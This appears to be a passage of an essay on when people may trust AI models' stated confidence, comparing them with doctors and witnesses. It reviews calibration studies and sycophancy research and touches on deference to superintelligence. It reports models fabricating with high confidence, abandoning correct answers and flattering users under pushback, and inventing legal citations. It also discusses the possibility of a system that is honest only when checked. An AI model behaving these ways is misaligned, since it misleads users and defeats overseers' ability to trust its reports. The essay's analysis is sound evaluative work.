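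A patient would find some of Lange's conditions hard to check. The makers of a medical imaging system can list the medical conditions for which researchers have tested it, but a general language model has no such clear boundary. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that a model may do very well at one task and fail at a neighboring one. A user may not notice when it has moved from the first to the second. The patient also needs a record of many similar cases to find out about repeated errors, and their own scan is only one case.

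The patient can look for a conflicting authority in a minute by asking another model. If the second model agrees, this may add little support for the first answer, because both models may share the same errors. If it disagrees, the patient faces Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts. Bell thinks that agreement, track records and signs of bias help people choose between AI systems much as they help them choose between human experts. Magnus is less hopeful. In *On trusting chatbots*, he surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

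Novel evidence is the easiest condition to act on. The patient can tell the model that the lump hasn't grown for years and ask again. But a model that tends to agree with users may be responding to the patient's obvious hope as well as to the new fact. To check for this, the patient could start a new conversation and state all the facts neutrally. If the new wording alone changes the answer, the patient should trust it less.

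Lange admits that few current systems would satisfy his account, which requires sustained accuracy in a field, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results. So can some specialized systems in finance and engineering that experts oversee and continually audit. Models have improved since he wrote this in October 2025, but better answers alone wouldn't meet his requirements, because users would still need a way to tell when those answers are unreliable.

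### What could replace an expert's character

Hardwig thought that laypeople must rely on an expert's competence, honesty, care and ability to judge the extent of their own knowledge. A model may have no character, but some of its features could serve the same purpose.

Test results can indicate a system's competence if the tests resemble the user's question. Marchal and colleagues want developers to agree on minimum standards in each field before they release a system widely, and to have experts supervise the tests. They also want tests of whether a system stays accurate as facts change, because most existing tests use fixed sets of questions and answers.

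Honesty is harder to replace. An honest doctor says what she believes. For a model without beliefs, we could instead ask whether its answer matches what its own searches and calculations found. A model that finds two conflicting studies and reports only the reassuring one fails this test. The designers' honesty also matters, because they could train the model to recommend their own products, just as the designers of a telephone queue can make it give false numbers. Guerrero's advice about experts whose interests differ from the listener's therefore applies to the company that makes the model.

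Care is sometimes easier to check in a model than in a doctor. A patient can't see how long a radiologist looked at the scan, but software can record which sources a model opened and which programs it ran. Marchal and colleagues recommend an audit trail that lists the evidence for a conclusion, the tools the model used and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. A record of actual searches is better evidence of care than the model's description of its work, which may be inaccurate.

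Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model can judge how much it knows. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, which tests whether models can identify medical questions that have no correct answer among the options. Models with high scores on ordinary medical questions didn't always identify them. Calibration measurements test this ability more generally.

### Warranted reliance

Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user is justified in relying on a particular output. In August 2026 they proposed three conditions, all of which they consider necessary in addition to accuracy, so doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. A system must make the limits of its competence clear, which they call epistemic humility. It must let users inspect, question and contest its answers. It must also not discount the knowledge or needs of some groups of users, which they call resistance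 to epistemic injustice.

They use *Mata v. Avianca* to show that humility has to last through a whole conversation. ChatGPT failed first by presenting invented cases without a warning, and again by confirming them when the lawyer asked. But a system that often declines to answer isn't necessarily humble. Their own example is AVA-AI, a research system that initially had only about 50 reports and declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions. Users took this as a sign that it wasn't very capable. After its developers expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

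Karnatak and colleagues also identify a risk for careful users, which they call misinformed deference. People can pay close attention to signs that a system is right and defer to it because of them, even though the signs are misleading. The framework distinguishes this from deferring without thinking and from deferring because of reliable signs. A patient who carefully distinguishes a model's 90% answers from its 60% answers shows misinformed deference if those numbers are unrelated to accuracy.

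The other two conditions are too strict to be requirements for justified belief. Patients usually can't inspect a radiologist's reasoning, and Sam can't inspect the workings of his thermometer, but both can have good reasons to rely on them. It may be enough that independent experts have inspected the system and published what they found. Users' own inspection matters more when nobody else has inspected the system.

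Injustice in an AI model affects whether people are justified in believing its answers when it makes those answers less accurate or less complete for some people. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study in which AI models compared job descriptions with résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. An employer shouldn't treat such a ranking as neutral evidence of who is qualified. But if a system treats one group badly in hiring and reads everyone's scans equally well, its unfairness doesn't give a patient reason to doubt a scan result, though it is still a reason to fix the system.

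### Deferring to a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference to superintelligence, an AI system that would be far better than people at almost every intellectual task, in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

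The principle is plausible for beliefs, but to apply it we would first have to know several things about the system. A system can be right more often than people and still usually be wrong. If we can answer 5% of some very hard questions correctly and the system can answer 40%, we should prefer its answers to our own, but be only 40% confident in each. We would need its record on similar questions, or a reason to trust its stated confidence, to know how strongly to believe an answer.

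We would also have to know that the system's answers express what it believes. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents might learn that deceiving others or withholding information is the best way to reach a goal. A system that is always honest and one that is honest only when people can check its answers would both answer a thousand checkable questions correctly, so the likelihood ratio for that record is 1. Someone who was 90% sure that a system was always honest should still be 90% sure after seeing the record. To learn more, they could ask questions whose answers they know but which the system can't recognize as a test, or study how it produces its answers.

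Marchal and colleagues suggest that once AI systems know more than people in some field, evaluators should look at whether their reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable. Plausibility and consistency are weak evidence, because a very capable system could argue plausibly and consistently for something false. Testability is more useful, because people can check a system's predictions about experiments nobody has done yet, just as they can check an eclipse prediction by Goldman's astronomer.

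## How well AI models' stated confidence tracks the truth

Researchers can measure how often stated confidence proves right much faster for a language model than for a doctor, because a model can answer thousands of questions with known answers. In results published in 2026, accuracy at a given level of confidence varies widely across models and kinds of question.

### Where the number comes from

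A language model generates text using the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and treat the largest as the model's confidence. For longer answers, they often use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the probability.

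A model's token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, rather than how likely it is to be true. If a model has just written "so the answer should be C", then C is almost certain to be the next answer token, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with the confidence that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models stated as numbers. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and the stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated.

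Chat assistant users normally see a model's confidence only as a number it writes. The model generates the digits of "90%" as it generates any other text, and they need not match its token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that on one of their tests, 91.4% of the confidence numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. People round in the same way, and the models probably learned this from human writing.

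A model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has about whether its answer is right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated close to the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence scored only 0.554 on AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). The entropy of the first token scored 0.701, and a simple classifier Cacioli trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.805.

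A user without access to any of this can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would know the model was guessing. But repetition doesn't expose a mistake the model makes every time. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1. It processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, so every attempt had the same source of error.

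### How training rewards guessing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage favors calibration because if the model gives some group of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down improves its predictions, and training pushes it toward better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after later training.

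A calibrated predictor of text still produces falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can at best spread its probability over the calendar, and a date drawn from that spread will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how much the model hasn't seen at all.

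Later training turns the model into an assistant and could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they end up favoring models that guess.

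Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

In a test of a simple remedy for errors, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question twice, and each model abstained unless it judged its own two answers consistent. Both errors and accuracy fell for all four models, which gives a developer who competes on accuracy a reason not to use the remedy.

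One proposal is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0, then guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, by answering, so it should abstain.

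This argument better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why their stated confidence is too high. A test that grades answers only as right or wrong gives a guess the same score whether the model states 30% or 95% confidence.

### How training raises the number

Human preferences may explain some of models' inflated confidence. Many developers train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, this training will reward models for sounding confident. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the automated raters often used in place of people tended to favor confident answers, whether or not those answers were right.

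In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, the assistant versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but their calibration error was about 16 percentage points higher. For Gemma 3 4B, calibration error rose from 6% to 42%.

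Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each assistant the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models rated their "own" answers 18 points higher on average when they replied with a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". A user can apply this finding by pasting a model's answer into a new conversation as the user's own suggestion and asking for the probability that it is right. Presenting answers as the user's reduced overconfidence in the experiment, but the researchers didn't test the large commercial assistants that most people use.

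Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly, but this may improve calibration without improving discrimination. A doctor who is right 70% of the time would be better calibrated if she told every patient she was 70% sure instead of 90%, but her confidence still wouldn't show which diagnoses were right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reported that three small models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. They trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for right answers and a penalty equal to the Brier score of its stated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, didn't rise.

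The method can correct only the confidence levels that a model uses. If a model almost never writes "20%", training can almost never reward it for doing so on a hard question. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence evenly. Similarly, in Cacioli's experiment, Gemma learned to be confident about everything when the training examples included only questions it usually got right. With the other questions included, it was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and 22% of those it marked 5%, but its overall accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

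### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Five were reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

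The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence level would therefore not correct the errors.

Michael and colleagues wrote questions about life spans so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. A model is told, for example, that a man has lived to at least 80. It guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

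The reasoning models were far better calibrated on these questions than the other models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% when the right figure was 53.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 53.4% when the right figure was 53.8%.

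### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later group of 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times, choosing one of four answers to each question and giving a probability from 0 to 100.

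Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The models were only slightly better than the volunteer at judging their own answers, though one person can't represent people in general.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks answers at random and honestly says 25% each time. This sounds damning, but it is partly a result of how the Brier score works. Someone who gets 70% right and always says 70% scores 0.21, despite knowing far more than the guesser. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which we can work out from the published results:

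| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer's confidence improved on that baseline the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's good score came more from being right often than from how well its confidence tracked the truth. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the five models that scored worse than the random guesser, but its confidence was still informative. Taking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence literally would be worse than ignoring it.

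Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models in the test, so newer models are not always well calibrated. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one.

### Confidence in invented facts

In some models, high confidence can be a warning sign. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (March 2026), Mason and Anand tested four small open models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B). Half of the 200 questions in their main experiment had known answers. The other half invited the models to make something up, for instance by asking about a disease that doesn't exist. The models expressed the most confidence when they were fabricating. The AUROC for their stated confidence was between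 0.28 and 0.36, where chance is 0.5, so a user would have done better by trusting the less confident answers more.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Gemma's stated confidence on ordinary trivia was nearly useless but not reversed, and the best models on ConfidenceBench lowered theirs to about 25% on questions whose answers they couldn't know. So the reversal is a danger mainly when someone asks a small model about something obscure or nonexistent.

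Entropy did better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.757, but it failed on citations. The models produced invented references more fluently than real ones, so entropy was lower for the invented ones. Looking up a reference is a better test than any measure of the model's confidence in it.

Mason and Anand prove that someone who sees only a model's text, and lacks the resources to check it, can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. The result applies to judging individual answers that nobody checks. Researchers can still check a sample of answers and publish how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

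### A model's forecasts of its own success

The newest model in these studies is OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On August 12, 2026, it listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. It chose conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, stated a probability for each, and then worked on them until September 1. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, excluded eight that someone had already solved and five with faulty statements.

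The average forecast for the remaining 87 open conjectures was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine (10.3%) in under three weeks, with computer-checked proofs, so the forecasts were far too high. They still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%).

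These numbers are the model's forecasts of its own success, made before it had found a proof, whereas the doctor's 90% is about a scan she has already read. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full solution. It forecast a 90% chance of solving one problem, then reduced the problem to inequalities that it couldn't prove. A model that makes this mistake in advance may still be good at judging a completed proof.

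The selection of problems also made overconfidence more likely. Anyone who looks through many problems and keeps the ones that seem easiest will include some that are harder than they look. The model might have looked less overconfident on problems someone else had chosen.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models mostly measure how often they produce falsehoods rather than calibration. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it falls when the model responds more often that it doesn't know. Anthropic describes hallucination in its Claude Sonnet 5 model as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

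Both are signs of progress on the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. But a model that declines half of the questions it would have got wrong may still state 95% confidence when it answers the other half. Users also cannot assume that a model's calibration record carries over to the next model in the series, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows. People who use the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models need calibration figures for those models on questions like their own.

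### When the user disagrees

If a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis but drops it as soon as the patient frowns, either she didn't have good grounds for 90% or she isn't reporting her real opinion now. Language models sometimes behave like this. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 14 models responded to objections such as "That's completely false." The researchers wrote the objections in advance and used them regardless of the model's answer, so the objections contained no new evidence.

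The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abandoned its claim in 40% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8%, though GPT-5.2 had also helped to write the questions. Larger and newer models weren't consistently more likely to keep their original claims.

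The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. The models apologized, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. When a reply includes "You're right, I apologize," it helps to check whether the answer itself has changed.

About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so when a model backed down on one of them, it was probably withdrawing a correct answer. Alnasser and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell by 17% on average, so those models must have given up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

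When a model stands by its answer after a user objects, that is evidence the answer is right only if the model does so more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and keeps 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones when a user objects. The user's confidence in the original answer should rise from 80% to about 89% if the model keeps it, and fall to about 42% if the model gives way. If the model instead keeps 65% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, the user's confidence should stay at 80% in both cases. Alnasser and colleagues' results are not enough to determine which pattern is more typical, because too few of the factual answers were wrong to begin with.

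### What a second model's agreement adds

Two models sometimes make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they're right. When Kalai and colleagues asked Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", both made errors like DeepSeek-V3's. Models can also repeat the same popular misconceptions. In Mason and Anand's experiment, entropy tended to be high on the same questions for all four models, with a correlation of 0.762. So the same questions tend to be difficult for different models, though this doesn't show that the models give the same wrong answers.

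On other questions, models make different mistakes from one another. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each invented a different one. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three unrelated, wrong meanings for the abbreviation "PGGB". If two models had given the same title, that would have been good evidence that it was right, because two models are unlikely to make up the same title by chance.

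Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, and a second gives the same answer in 80% of the cases where the first is right. How much its agreement adds depends on how often it repeats the first model's mistakes:

| Kind of question | Second model repeats the first one's mistake | Credence when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure name or date, which each would have to invent | 2% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no question, independent errors | 20% | 94% |
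| Popular misconception | 60% | 84% |

The percentages in the middle column are illustrative, but their order should hold. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lump is benign, two models that are both wrong will always agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on an obscure date. If the models may share a misconception, a web search or a calculation is a better check than a second model that answers from memory.

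### From a stated number to a credence

For ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about conjectures, the record looks like this:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When this model gives a similar problem 55%, a mathematician should therefore be about 5% confident that it will succeed. If the model gives 85%, the table suggests 38%, but that comes from three successes out of eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%. The single problem in the top band is far too little evidence to conclude that a forecast of 90% is worse than one of 80%. Combining the top two bands gives three successes out of nine, so it is reasonable to read any forecast of 80% or more as "about a third".

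These percentages apply only to problems about as hard as these. For easier or harder ones, the likelihood ratio is more useful. Four of the nine successes had forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 13 of the 78 failures, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. If the model usually solves half the problems in an easier set, a forecast of 75% or more should raise the mathematician's credence from 50% to about 73%. A forecast below 75% has a ratio of about 0.67 and should lower that credence from 50% to 40%. Both ratios are rough because there were only nine successes.

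The same method works for finished answers, but it uses a different record. Suppose a model is right about 80% of scans like the patient's, and it states 90% confidence or more twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A stated 90% should then raise the patient's confidence in the answer to about 89%. If nobody has measured how the model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy on scans, the patient should stay close to 80%.

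## Why listeners trust confident speakers, and when that goes wrong

Premise 2 of the argument about the doctor is that she is confident the lump is benign. The patient has to infer this from the doctor's words and manner, and the inference fails if the doctor is exaggerating or if the patient mistakes something else, such as a quick reply or a long explanation, for confidence. Even a patient who judges the doctor's confidence correctly may give it more weight than her record supports.

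### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested for it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

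This preference needn't cost an investor money. Suppose both advisers expect the same stocks to rise and are right about three quarters of them, but one always says 95% and the other 75%. An investor who buys one share of each recommended stock will do equally well with either adviser, though one who borrows heavily because of the 95% may be ruined. But the students also made a factual mistake in the third experiment, where the adviser's confidence affected how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made.

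Listeners tend to trust confident speakers, but not always. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that near-certainty was reasonable. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), moderately confident expert witnesses were the most credible.

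### Confident witnesses who make a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that confidence can count against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some doubt. But in the versions where the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half, they found the doubtful witness more credible.

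In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people trust confident speakers because they assume by default that confidence is a sign of being right. Once people have evidence about how a speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, they use that instead.

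It makes sense for listeners to lose more trust in a speaker after a confident error than after a tentative one. Suppose a witness says she is 95% sure, and a listener thinks she is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be right only 60% of the time. A well-calibrated witness would be wrong 5% of the time and the overconfident one 40%, so after one error the probability that she is well calibrated falls from 50% to 11%. If another witness says he is 60% sure, and the listener thinks he is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be right only half the time, one error lowers that probability only from 50% to 44%.

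Listeners also consider whether the speaker had good reasons, which is the subject of premise 3 of the argument. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, gave 108 people depositions from two witnesses who disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both witnesses named the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure of it. At first, 63% of participants believed the confident witness's deposition. This fell to 22% when they learned that the man hadn't been in the car, then returned to 63% when they learned that he had an identical twin who was friends with the driver.

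In a second experiment with 109 people, both witnesses had named the right man. When participants learned this, belief in the confident witness rose from 65% to 74%. It fell to 49% when they learned that the passenger had his back turned throughout, so neither witness could have seen his face. The confident witness had been right by luck, and participants no longer preferred his account of the accident.

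These participants did roughly what the argument about the doctor requires. They treated confidence as a sign of good reasons and stopped trusting witnesses who turned out not to have them. But the experimenters told them exactly what each witness could see. A patient who learns that a doctor was wrong usually hears the explanation from the doctor, and can't tell whether it is a good reason for the mistake or an excuse.

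### Advisers whose record is hidden

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how people respond to advice when the adviser's record of accuracy is easy to see, hard to see or missing. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win lottery tickets for accurate guesses. After each guess, they saw advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser might, for example, be "65% confident" that the weight was in a certain ten-pound range. Participants could then revise their guess. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. Half of each kind were right about the first five photographs, and half were wrong about all five.

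In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They rated accurate advisers slightly higher when the advisers were confident (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5), and inaccurate ones lower (2.23 against 2.84). The adviser's confidence made no clear difference to how far participants moved their guesses. They moved further toward the advice of accurate advisers, but still moved about halfway toward the advice of inaccurate ones.

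The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some could find out for free, some couldn't find out at all, and the rest could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. They could win at most two tickets on each photograph.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Average move toward a confident adviser | Average move toward an unconfident adviser |
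|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale, and the participant bought some | 67% | 68% |
| For sale, and the participant bought none | 83% | 42% |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Without a record, people moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, whether it was right or wrong. This was reasonable, because a 95% claim should move a listener more than a 30% claim if nothing suggests that the adviser is badly calibrated. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because participants chose whether to buy, and those who did may already have been more careful.

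Confidence also made participants less likely to check whether their adviser was accurate. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought information about the adviser's accuracy, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers therefore have more influence to lose if they are found to be wrong, but are less likely to be found out.

### When confidence is cheap to fake

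Pozzi and Mazzarella describe confidence as a commitment. A speaker who says "I'm certain" invites the listener to rely on the claim and risks some reputation if it is wrong. If confident errors damage a speaker's reputation, people with weak evidence have a reason not to sound sure, so confidence is some evidence that the speaker has good grounds for the claim.

Suppose sounding certain wins a financial adviser 10 extra clients, and getting caught in a confident error loses 50. Exaggerating then gains more clients than it loses, on average, whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. A weather forecaster is almost certain to be caught. A doctor who wrongly calls a lump benign may be caught, but one who wrongly urges an operation may not be, because the patient never learns what would have happened without it. A seller who will never meet the buyer again has little to lose even if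 caught.

Tetterton and Warren (2005) studied mock jurors who watched witnesses tell deliberate lies, and concluded that relying on a witness's confidence can make deception harder to detect. Liars' actual confidence in a claim is near zero however sure they sound, because they know it is false.

Competition can make exaggeration worse. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) quotes a report of an experiment by Don Moore in which volunteers guessed weights over eight rounds and bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds. This trend toward precision stopped when buyers chose only whether to buy advice, which suggests that the advisers had been trying to outdo one another.

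The buyers in Moore's experiment paid for apparent certainty, much as clients pay for polish in the courtrooms that Brewer and Goldman warn about. If 80% of real experts and 40% of pretenders can answer an objection quickly and smoothly, an answer like that doubles the odds that the speaker is an expert. But if coaching raises both figures to 95%, it no longer helps listeners tell experts from pretenders. The more listeners rely on smoothness, the more speakers gain by buying coaching.

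### Admitting what one doesn't know

If confidence is easy to fake, perhaps listeners should look for speakers who sometimes admit uncertainty. In *The Humility Heuristic*, Skipper (2020) proposes the rule that "people worth trusting admit to what they don't know". In his example, a foreign minister at a press conference is asked whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, and she says the government doesn't know enough to answer. Asked whether a policy would have a certain effect, she says yes. Her admission is some reason to believe her second answer, because a minister who would say anything convenient would probably have claimed to know the answer to both questions.

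Let p be the claim an adviser asserts and q some other claim. The Humility Heuristic is then

P(p, given that the adviser asserts p and admits not knowing whether q) > P(p, given that the adviser asserts p).

To see when this holds, we can use Bayes's theorem to write the probability that the adviser's assertion is false as

P(adviser asserts p, given that p is false) × P(p is false) / P(adviser asserts p).

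Skipper proves that three conditions are together enough for the admission to lower this probability:

- The admission makes the adviser less likely to assert p if p is false.
- The admission isn't itself evidence against p.
- The admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert p.

The first condition reduces the first term, and the other two ensure that nothing offsets the reduction. Skipper thinks all three usually hold, but gives exceptions. If a friend tells you that Paris is the capital of France and then admits not knowing the capital of Italy, you should trust the friend less about France, because people who know one usually know the other. A doctor who calls a lump benign but admits that she doesn't know what a normal scan looks like gives the patient a reason to find another doctor.

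For example, suppose half of all doctors are careful and half are bluffers. Both kinds call 90% of benign lumps benign, but careful doctors call only 10% of malignant lumps benign, while bluffers call 50% of them benign. If a patient starts out 50% confident that a lump is benign, hearing the doctor say so raises that confidence to 75%. The doctor then adds that she doesn't know what caused the lump. If careful doctors admit this 60% of the time and bluffers 20%, whether the lump is benign or malignant, the patient's confidence should rise to about 82%. Skipper's third condition fails here, because careful doctors call fewer lumps benign overall. The heuristic still works, because the conditions are sufficient but not individually necessary.

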